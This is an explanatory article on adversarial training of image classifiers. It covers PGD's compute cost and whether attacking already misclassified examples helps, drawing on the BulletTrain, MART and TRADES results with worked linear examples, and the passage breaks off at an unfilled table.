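# Why attacking already misclassified training examples wastes compute in robust training

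## What is adversarial training, and where does its compute go?

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier robust, so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. An attack first alters each training input to raise the network's error as much as possible. The network then learns from the altered input with the original, correct label. The method has held up against strong attacks where most rival defences have failed, but it is slow, because finding the alterations usually takes several times as much computation as learning from them.

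Standard practice runs that search with equal effort on every training example. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of this effort is unnecessary, because training doesn't need a harder version of an example the network already gets wrong. It proposes spending the compute on examples that the network gets right but an attack can still flip, and presents a faster training method based on this idea.

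### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, by changing an image's pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They also attacked a much simpler model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

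Their explanation relies mostly on addition. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, each in the direction that worsens the score, shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make. In most work on images, it limits each pixel separately. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 of the pixel range. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, researchers often allow 0.3 of the range, which is much larger but suits images that are nearly black and white.

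### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses.

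No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Each update begins with a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel's value rose. The attack keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection, written Π, then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

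For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. A pixel with an original value of 100 can therefore range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the first two steps move it to 105 and then 107. The third step would move it to 109, but the projection brings it back to 108, where it stays for the rest of the attack.

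After the last attack step, the training algorithm computes the loss at the perturbed input and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss, provided the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

The attack takes seven steps rather than one because a network's loss surface bends, so the direction that raises the loss fastest at the start may not do so a little further on. One step is enough for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. Networks trained on one-step attacks can also fail abruptly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly 0% while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even rises.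 Several newer one-step methods avoid this collapse, but multi-step PGD is still the standard researchers judge them against.

### Counting the cost

Each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one such pass per batch, for the weight update. Adversarial training with an N-step attack needs N + 1, so it takes about N + 1 times as much compute. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this count, and Hua and colleagues round it to N, which they put between 7 and 20. Ten steps is the usual default in research code, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). At ten steps, the attack accounts for 10 of every 11 passes, or 91%.

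Measured times are lower than the count would imply. The table compares the ratio N + 1 with timings from Shafahi and colleagues, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026), and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026).

| Measurement | N | Ordinary training | PGD training | Measured ratio | N + 1 |
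|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 8 |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.25 min | 18.73 min | 5.8 | 11 |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 8.07 min | 36.63 min | 4.5 | 11 |
| Asante and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 64.68 min | 230.21 min | 3.6 | 11 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST, one epoch | 10 | 5.4 s (fitted) | 32.3 s | 6.0 | 11 |

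Johnson and Rim fitted a straight line to their timings and got 5.4 + 2.65N seconds per epoch (one pass over the training set), where N is the number of attack steps. On their hardware, each attack step therefore took about half as long as an epoch's ordinary work. Part of the gap probably comes from jobs that the attack does not repeat, such as loading data and updating weights. An attack step also needs only the gradient for the input, so software that skips the weight gradients does less work in each backward pass. The ratios are rough. Asante and colleagues report that training took about twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although both have the same number of training images.

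Attacking fewer examples can save at most the time that the attack takes, which is 72 to 83% of the total in the table's ten-step rows, rather than 91%. The share can be higher elsewhere. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), which deals with networks that locate objects in images, generating the perturbations took 85 to 99% of the time for each batch.

The compute required still affects what researchers attempt. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained the same mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with about twenty methods. Standard PGD training took about 7,000 seconds, and most one-step methods took between 1,800 and 3,000. Those times are tolerable for small images, but on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten steps to three to save computation. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025),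 robust training of one large vision-language model, CLIP ViT-L/14, took about six days on four A100 processors.

### Signed margin and the three groups

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's predicted class changes. An example's signed margin is its distance from that boundary, positive if the network classifies the example correctly and negative if not.

Finding the distance exactly in a deep network is itself an expensive search, so a cheaper stand-in is common. A network produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, subtract the highest score among the wrong classes from the score of the correct class:

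$$\mathrm{margin}(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{j \neq y} f(x)_j$$

This logit margin has the same sign as the signed margin, but its size does not measure distance to the boundary. Where the scores change steeply, an input with a large logit margin can still be close to it.

Hua and colleagues sort training examples by whether the current network classifies them correctly before and after an attack. The network gets a misclassified example wrong even without an attack. It gets a boundary example right when clean but wrong once the attack has used its full budget, and it gets a robust example right both times. They use the same scheme for random corruptions such as noise. Identifying a misclassified example takes only the forward pass on the clean input, but properly telling a boundary example from a robust one takes an attack, and a weak attack will leave some boundary examples looking robust.

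A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates the groups. Its weights are w = (5, 5) and its offset is b = −5, so its score is 5x₁ + 5x₂ − 5, and it predicts +1 when the score is positive. Suppose four points all have the correct label +1, and the attack can change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.1. The attack lowers the score most by subtracting 0.1 from both coordinates, which reduces every point's score by 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1.

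| Point | Clean score | Attacked score | Signed margin | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | −4 | −5 | −0.40 | misclassified |
| (0.3, 0.4) | −1.5 | −2.5 | −0.15 | misclassified |
| (0.55, 0.55) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 | boundary |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | robust |

The signed margin here is the score divided by 10, which is how far both coordinates must move to reach the boundary. The boundary group contains the points with margins between 0 and the budget of 0.1. The attack changes the predicted class of only one of the four points, (0.55, 0.55).

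Examples can change groups during training. Suppose a few updates move the offset from −5 to −3, which raises every clean score by 2. The point (0.3, 0.4) now scores 0.5 clean and −0.5 under attack, so it has become a boundary example, while (0.55, 0.55) scores 2.5 clean and 1.5 under attack and has become robust. In a real network, examples also move the other way, because an update that helps in one region can push the boundary past examples in another. In the MNIST training run that Hua and colleagues tracked, the misclassified share shrank over the epochs and the robust share grew. The boundary group was small compared with the other two.

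They call a training example an "outlier" if the network currently misclassifies it. In statistics the word means an unusual data point, and in discussions of data quality it often suggests a wrong label, but neither is implied here. An untrained network facing ten equally common classes gets about nine examples in ten wrong, so at the start of training nearly every example is an outlier in this sense, including typical images with correct labels. A hard example, by contrast, is one that the network gets wrong over much of training.

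### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. If the four points above were a test set, the original classifier would have a clean accuracy of 50% and a robust accuracy of 25%.

It matters which attack is used to measure robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

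That last test, PGD-20, is common in papers on faster training, but it is fairly weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre perturbation. It also usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident, so the attack has no direction to follow.

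Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the model is highly confident. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. A test input counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under all four attacks.

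Networks trained with ordinary PGD usually lose only a few points of robust accuracy when tested with AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' model fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Training methods that take shortcuts are riskier, because the network may learn to resist mainly the attack it trained on. In Pan and Yao's comparison, a one-step method called LIET scored higher than PGD training with weight averaging under PGD-20 (56.12% to 54.28%) but lower under AutoAttack (49.99% to 50.49%). Claims that a method uses less compute and loses no robustness often rest on gaps of about that size, so a tie or a narrow win under PGD-20 alone is weak evidence for them.

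## Why should a harder version of a misclassified example add nothing?

Hua and colleagues argue that a misclassified example has a negative margin, so there is no need to generate a "harder" version of it and train on that. Robust training aims to widen the margin around each example until no perturbation within the budget can reach the decision boundary. A boundary example has a positive margin that is too small, and training on an attacked version helps to widen it. A robust example already has a large enough margin. A misclassified example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so it has no margin to widen, and the network must first learn to classify the clean input correctly.

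BulletTrain presents this as a hypothesis to test. The idea comes partly from hard example mining, a way to speed up the training of support vector machines, which are classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin. That method keeps a working set of examples that violate the current margin and retrains on those. Misclassified examples violate the margin too, so they stay in the set. BulletTrain also keeps them in training, but uses the clean input. It therefore disagrees with standard practice only about whether the attacked version of a misclassified example teaches the network anything that the clean version doesn't.

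### Counting errors

The simplest way to score a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under attack, an example's loss is 1 if any input within the budget gets the wrong answer:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{c(x+\delta) \neq y\}$$

Here c(x) is the class the network predicts. The budget always allows a perturbation of zero, so a misclassified example already has the maximum robust loss of 1 before the attack starts.

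Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express the same fact as an identity. They take two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The robust error then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

$$R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0], \qquad R_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr[X \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of the boundary},\; f(X)Y > 0]$$

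The natural error is the share of misclassified examples, and the boundary error is the share of boundary examples. Only the boundary error depends on the budget. The four points of the earlier linear example have a natural error of 2/4 and a boundary error of 1/4, so their robust error, the sum of the two, is 3/4. A budget of 0.6 would also make the point (1, 1) a boundary example, but the natural error would stay at 2/4.

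Zhang and colleagues also construct a case where reducing one part of the robust error increases the other. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary, so its error stays at 50% under an attack of any strength.

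A defender of standard practice could accept the identity and still want to attack misclassified examples, because the identity shows what an attack can add to the error count, not what the network should train on. Suppose an update moves the point (0.3, 0.4) just over the boundary. The natural error falls by a quarter, the boundary error rises by a quarter, and the robust error stays the same. To lower the robust error, training has to move the point a further ε past the boundary, and training on the attacked version aims for that whole distance from the start.

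The training method that Zhang and colleagues build on the identity, called TRADES, does perturb every example. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi(f(X)Y) + \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \varepsilon} \phi(f(X)f(X')/\lambda)\Big\}$$

where φ is a smooth loss and λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The first term is an ordinary loss on the clean input. The second comes from an upper bound on the boundary error, and the bound drops the condition that the clean prediction is right. It compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the prediction at the clean one, not with the label. On a misclassified example, this term therefore rewards the network for giving the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood.

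### A margin of zero has no gradient

A more direct argument about training comes from Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, who try to increase the margins themselves. They define an example's margin as the length of the shortest perturbation that leaves the network with a wrong answer:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \|\delta^*\| = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L^{01}_\theta(x+\delta, y) = 1$$

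For a correctly classified example, this margin is the distance to the decision boundary. A misclassified example needs no perturbation to be misclassified, so its margin is zero, whereas its signed margin is negative. The four points have margins of 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.5 by this definition.

Their central theorem is that gradient descent on the loss at x + δ*, the nearest input that the network gets wrong, increases the margin when the step size is suitable. If the loss and the distance measure are smooth enough, the margin's gradient is proportional to the loss gradient at that input. For the networks in common use, which are not smooth everywhere, they prove a weaker version, in which some change to the weights reduces the loss at x + δ* and any such reduction widens the margin.

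None of this helps a misclassified example. If the network gets an input clearly wrong, a tiny change to the weights leaves it wrong, and the margin stays at zero. The margin's gradient is therefore zero as well, and maximising margins gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Ding and colleagues handle such examples with a separate term in the objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \sum_{\text{correct}} \big[d_{\max} - d_\theta(x,y)\big]_+ \;+\; \beta \sum_{\text{misclassified}} J_\theta(x,y)$$

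The first sum covers the examples that the current network gets right. The plus sign after the brackets means that a negative value counts as zero, so training widens these margins only until they reach a chosen limit, d_max. The second sum covers the misclassified examples, for which J is an ordinary classification loss on the clean input. The constant β balances the two sums. In each batch, the algorithm first makes its predictions, then searches for perturbations only for the examples it got right. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, apply the same rule more simply, by setting the budget to zero for misclassified examples because "it does not make sense to study their robustness".

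The zero gradient is partly a product of the definition, though. The signed margin does have a gradient at a misclassified example, because moving the boundary towards the example makes its margin less negative. A formula in Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, shows where to look for it. They calculate how fast the boundary moves away from an example during training:

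$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

Here φ is the logit margin, θ′ is the direction in which the weights are moving, q depends on how one measures distance, and x̂ is the point on the boundary nearest to the example. The formula is evaluated at x̂, not at the example.

Xu and colleagues define this speed only for correctly classified examples, but for a linear classifier the same formula gives the rate of change of the signed margin on both sides of the boundary. The boundary point nearest to the misclassified point (0.3, 0.4) is (0.45, 0.55). An attack with a budget of 0.1 moves the example away from the boundary, to (0.2, 0.3). The clean input is therefore closer than the attacked one to where changing the network would help most directly. This is a better reason for leaving the example alone than the zero gradient, because it doesn't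 depend on treating all wrong answers as equally wrong.

### When the budget exceeds the margin

Ding and colleagues also analyze how ordinary adversarial training with a fixed budget ε affects an example's margin. If ε equals the margin, training increases the margin exactly. If ε is smaller, training increases a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, training increases only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. A misclassified example has a margin of zero, so every attack on it falls in this last case.

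A full-strength attack on a boundary example also exceeds the example's margin, which is by definition smaller than the budget. Taken alone, the theorem is a reason to attack boundary examples more gently, as MMA training does by stopping at the boundary. It doesn't justify BulletTrain's choice to give them the full attack. Xu and colleagues measured how often adversarial training moves the boundary closer to the examples it is meant to make more robust. They ran one training step on a partly trained CIFAR-10 network and checked the correctly classified examples in that batch with margins under 8/255. The boundary moved closer to 29.4% of them. For a network with no robust training, the figure was 28.8%.

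Ding and colleagues' experiments fit the theorem, but they don't isolate the effect of how misclassified examples are treated. The experiments compared PGD training at a budget of 2.5 with MMA training on CIFAR-10, using straight-line distance. Of 500 random training examples, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 at the end of PGD training, against 20.4% for MMA. The two methods also treat correctly classified examples differently, so the gap could come from either difference.

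A second, more useful comparison is between networks trained with the full attack budget from the start and networks whose budget grew from zero over 50 epochs. Most examples are misclassified early in training, so the gradual schedule avoids attacking many misclassified examples at full strength. With a final budget of 24/255, the fixed schedule reached only 10.90% clean accuracy, about the rate of guessing, while the gradual schedule reached 58.36%. At the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was nearly the same, at 46.47% with the fixed schedule and 46.19% with the gradual one. This evidence is indirect because the gradual schedule weakens the attack on every example, not just the misclassified ones, but it suggests that full-strength attacks early in training neither helped nor hurt much at 8/255.

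### Which way the attack pushes

An attack raises the loss, which for a misclassified example means moving the input deeper into the wrong class. In the linear case, the attack moves the point (0.3, 0.4) from a signed margin of −0.15 to −0.25. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) make the same observation in *A3T* about linear models with logistic loss.

For a boundary example, the attack starts from an input on the right side of the boundary and finds one on the wrong side. Training on that new input with the correct label addresses a mistake the network did not make on the clean example. If the network already misclassifies the clean example, the attack produces a second wrong answer further from the boundary.

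A perturbation can also make a misclassified example easier. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes? (2020)* reserves the term "adversarial example" for perturbed versions of inputs that the classifier gets right, and calls a misclassified input that has been perturbed into the correct class a "hypocritical example". Neither of the two misclassified points in the linear example can be made into a hypocritical example within the budget, since they would need to move by 0.15 and 0.40. But any perturbation towards the boundary still makes them easier, and the argument against harder versions does not settle whether easier ones could be useful.

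The attack follows the loss, but in a deep network with many classes, a higher loss does not always mean a worse answer. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, illustrated here with ten classes. Suppose one perturbation makes the network assign a probability of 0.11 to the correct class, 0.09 to one other class and 0.10 to each of the rest. The answer is right, but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Another perturbation makes it assign 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to one wrong class, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation, even though only the second fools the network.

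An attack could also raise the loss on a misclassified example while making the answer correct. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.49 and another class 0.51 on the clean input. An attack could raise the loss to 2.21 and still make the true class the most likely one. These probabilities are constructed, but they show that raising the loss on a misclassified example is guaranteed to move it away from the boundary only for simple models.

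### From 0-1 loss to the loss in use

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on counting errors. Networks do not train on the error count, or 0-1 loss, because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, so its gradient gives no direction. Zhang and colleagues note that minimising it is computationally intractable in general, even without an attack. Practitioners instead minimise a smooth surrogate, such as cross-entropy, scaled to be at least as large as the 0-1 loss. Lowering the surrogate then lowers an upper bound on the error.

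Robey and colleagues argue that the network can be trained on an upper bound on the classification error, such as cross-entropy, because minimising the bound keeps the error down. They object to using the same bound for the attack, since maximising it need not raise the error. They propose that the attack instead maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, and that the network minimise cross-entropy at the resulting input.

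In its exact form, the attacker's problem is to maximize the 0-1 loss. For an example that is already misclassified, the zero perturbation achieves the maximum loss of 1, so the clean input is a valid solution. A training method that leaves misclassified examples clean is therefore consistent with the exact problem. Every other perturbation that keeps the answer wrong is equally valid, and the 0-1 loss can't be used to choose between them. The choice matters only because the network then trains on a smooth loss, which differs from one wrong input to another.

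### How the attack changes the gradient

The size of that difference can be calculated for a linear classifier. The derivation below is original to this reference. It starts from the linear attack that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which lowers the score of a point labelled +1 by ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. The logistic loss under attack is therefore

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + \exp(-s')\big), \qquad s' = w \cdot x + b - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

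Gradient descent moves the weights and the offset in these directions:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(s')}\,\big(x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big), \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(s')}$$

The fraction 1/(1 + exp(s′)) determines how strongly the example affects the boundary. Without an attack, the clean score s replaces s′, and the term ε·sign(w) disappears. In the four-point example, the attack lowers every score by 1.

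| Point | Group | Clean pull | Attacked pull | Increase | Added shrinking of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | misclassified | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.01 | 0.099 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | misclassified | 0.818 | 0.924 | 0.11 | 0.092 |
| (0.55, 0.55) | boundary | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.24 | 0.062 |
| (1, 1) | robust | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The attack increases the pull most for the boundary example. The misclassified point (0.1, 0.1) already pulls almost as hard as any example can, so the attack adds little. It adds exactly as much to the pull of the robust point (1, 1), because the logistic curve is symmetric, but that point's pull is still weak after the attack. By this measure, attacking a badly misclassified example is as unproductive as attacking a safely robust one.

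An attack increases an example's pull most when the clean score is half the amount that the attack removes. This is the middle of the boundary group, where the point (0.55, 0.55) lies. The increase falls off smoothly on both sides, with no jump where the answer changes from right to wrong. A point with a clean score of −0.1 is misclassified, but an attack still raises its pull from 0.525 to 0.750, about nine-tenths of the largest possible increase. A harder version of a misclassified example therefore adds exactly nothing under 0-1 loss. Under logistic loss, it adds almost nothing if the example is badly misclassified, but much more if the example is only just wrong.

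A stronger attack widens the gap between the two groups. A misclassified example has a clean pull of at least 0.5 and no pull can exceed 1, so an attack can add at most 0.5. A boundary example can gain more than that. If the attack lowered every score by 4 instead of 1, the pull of an example in the middle of the boundary group would rise from 0.12 to 0.88, while the pull of the point (0.3, 0.4) would rise from 0.82 to just under 1.

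The same limit applies to cross-entropy in a deep network. Ding and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient equals the gradient of a smoothed logit margin multiplied by one minus the probability the network gives the correct class. When the network misclassifies an example, another class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at least 0.5 before any attack.

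The exception for narrowly wrong examples matters more if there are many of them. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks (2020)* found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, under both standard and adversarial training. This doesn't show that an attack would still add much to most of them, because the pull depends on the scores rather than on distance, and the same study found that networks usually assign high confidence to their wrong answers too. If the scores change steeply between an image and the boundary, the image can be very close to the boundary and still have a score far below zero, which means its pull is already close to 1.

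### The weights shrink as well

The last column of the table is evidence against BulletTrain. The attack adds a term that shrinks every weight by ε times the attacked pull, and this term is largest for misclassified examples. The two misclassified points account for three-quarters of the total shrinking in the table, and leaving them clean would remove that share.

The attack lowers each score by ε‖w‖₁, so shrinking the weights until ‖w‖₁ falls from 5 to 4 would reduce the damage from 1 to 0.8 for every example, including those the network gets right. Attacking a misclassified example during training can therefore make the network less sensitive in general, even if it does little for that example. The 0-1 argument leaves out this effect because it treats each example separately.

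It is less clear whether the extra shrinking helps overall. Smaller weights also lower the scores of correctly classified points, and if every weight and the offset shrank by the same proportion, the boundary would not move. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the adversarial term to L1 weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of absolute weights. They note that the adversarial term can fade once the network classifies examples correctly with high confidence, while weight decay does not. On a misclassified example, the adversarial term cannot fade because the pull stays above one half. They warn that if a model is too simple to fit its data, adversarial training "will simply worsen underfitting".

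"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports experiments on MNIST that show how much the fading of the adversarial penalty can matter. Training a maxout network with an adversarial budget of 0.25 gave good results, but weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. The comparison is loose, because weight decay acts on one layer and the attack on the input, but it is a reason not to assume that shrinking the weights more is always better.

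An attack's net effect on each point combines the stronger pull with the shrinking. We can measure it by how much the point's own clean score changes after one gradient step on the weights and the offset. For the boundary point, training on the attacked version raises that score 54% more than training on the clean version with the same step size. The attacked version raises the score 7% more for (0.3, 0.4) and 1% less for (0.1, 0.1). The robust point's rise more than doubles, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 per unit of step size. These percentages depend on where the zero of each input coordinate lies, so they would differ for another dataset.

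A deep network has no equivalent of the simple term x − ε·sign(w). The attack changes which internal features respond to the input, so it can change what the network learns from a misclassified example even when the multiplier barely changes. The limit of one half applies only to the multiplier, and the attack can still change the direction of the gradient being multiplied.

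## What happens to robustness when misclassified examples are left unperturbed?

For a linear classifier we can calculate what an attack adds to training, but for a deep network we have to measure it. The obvious test is to train one network with attacks on its misclassified examples and one without, then compare their robust accuracy. Two papers report such tests, and their results seem to conflict. Hua and colleagues left misclassified MNIST examples unperturbed and found no loss of robustness. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, did something similar on CIFAR-10, and robustness fell sharply. Both studies still trained on the clean versions of these images, unlike experiments that prune hard examples altogether.

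### One group at a time on MNIST

Hua and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network for ten epochs with a budget of 0.3. Their baseline used seven PGD steps on every example and reached 90.6% robust accuracy against a 100-step attack with 20 random restarts. They then used no steps for one group of examples and tried zero to seven for the other two.

The experiment sorted the examples by running a separate ten-step attack on every batch. This would take far too much compute in practice, but it makes sorting errors an unlikely explanation for the results. Each step was longer when there were fewer of them, so the steps together could always cover 1.7 times the perturbation budget. Using fewer steps therefore made the attack less precise without making it smaller, and an image stayed unchanged only when it was given zero steps.

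When misclassified examples were left unperturbed, the best run's robust accuracy was 1 point above the baseline. The best run without attacks on robust examples reached 89.2%, 1.4 points below the baseline, and no setting without attacks on boundary examples got above 40%.

That extra point is weak evidence that attacking misclassified examples does harm. It comes from comparing the best of many settings with a single baseline, and the best of many noisy results is usually a little inflated by chance. But the other two groups had the same advantage and still fell short of the baseline, so the experiment gives decent support to the more modest claim that attacks on misclassified examples were unnecessary for this network.

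MNIST is a favourable test of that claim, because networks soon get nearly all the digits right. Wang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with PGD at the same budget, and it classified 99.11% of clean test digits correctly. If the network in the BulletTrain experiment did about as well, it had few misclassified examples left by the end, and most of the skipped attacks fell in the early epochs. The result would then mainly apply to early training, and it could differ on a harder dataset, where many examples stay misclassified for longer.

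### A fixed set on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacking misclassified examples affects robustness. They first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. The finished network misclassified 13% of the training images, or about 6,500. They put these images in one set and an equal number of correctly classified images in a comparison set. They then trained the same network again several times, each time changing the treatment of one set and attacking all the other training images as usual.

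Robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell drastically when Wang and colleagues left the misclassified set clean, but changed only slightly when they left the comparison set clean. When they attacked the misclassified set with a single step instead of ten, robustness barely changed, while the same substitution on the comparison set tended to lower it. They published these results as curves, without exact figures.

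In its standard form, the one-step attack moves every pixel by the full budget. It is weaker than PGD only because the direction of its perturbation is less refined. A stronger attack on the misclassified examples was useless in this experiment, since ten steps did no better than one. But perturbing them at all helped robustness considerably, which contradicts the claim that they can be left unperturbed without loss.

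One possible reason why precision mattered less for the misclassified set is that the network already gets those images wrong, so even an imprecise attack will usually return an image that it misclassifies. On a boundary example, an imprecise attack may return an image that the network still gets right. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The small effect of the comparison set is consistent with the collapse on MNIST. Wang and colleagues selected images that the network classified correctly when clean, so the set can contain both boundary and robust examples. It made up only 13% of the training data. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, withheld attacks from every boundary example in every batch.

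### The MART loss

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the ten-step attack and adding a penalty when the network's predictions changed under attack. This improved robustness significantly when they applied it to the misclassified set, and somewhat less when they applied it to the comparison set. They built a training method on this result and called it MART, for misclassification aware adversarial training. Its loss for one example is

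$$\ell = \mathrm{BCE}(p(\hat{x}), y) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the version PGD produces, and p is the network's probability for each class. The constant λ controls the strength of the penalty, and Wang and colleagues set it to 5 in their main comparisons.

BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(\hat{x}), y) = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\hat{x})\big)$$

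The first part is ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image, and it falls as the correct class becomes more probable. The second part rises when any one wrong class has a high probability, so minimizing it lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. MART applies both parts to every example.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

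$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big) = \sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\hat{x})}$$

The consistency penalty is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for the clean and attacked images. Like the similar term in TRADES, it rewards consistency even when the network's answer is wrong, but BCE pushes the prediction for the attacked image towards the correct class. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that the two terms partly cancel, and that the consistency penalty softens the effect of very hard attacked images.

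The last factor, 1 − p_y(x), is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the clean image. Wang and colleagues first wrote the method in terms of 0-1 losses, with a consistency penalty that applied only to misclassified examples. They then replaced that condition with this continuous weight to make it trainable.

The table works through the loss for invented predictions over three classes, with the correct class listed first and λ = 5.

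| Example | Clean probabilities | Probabilities used for x̂ | BCE | KL | Weight | Weighted penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
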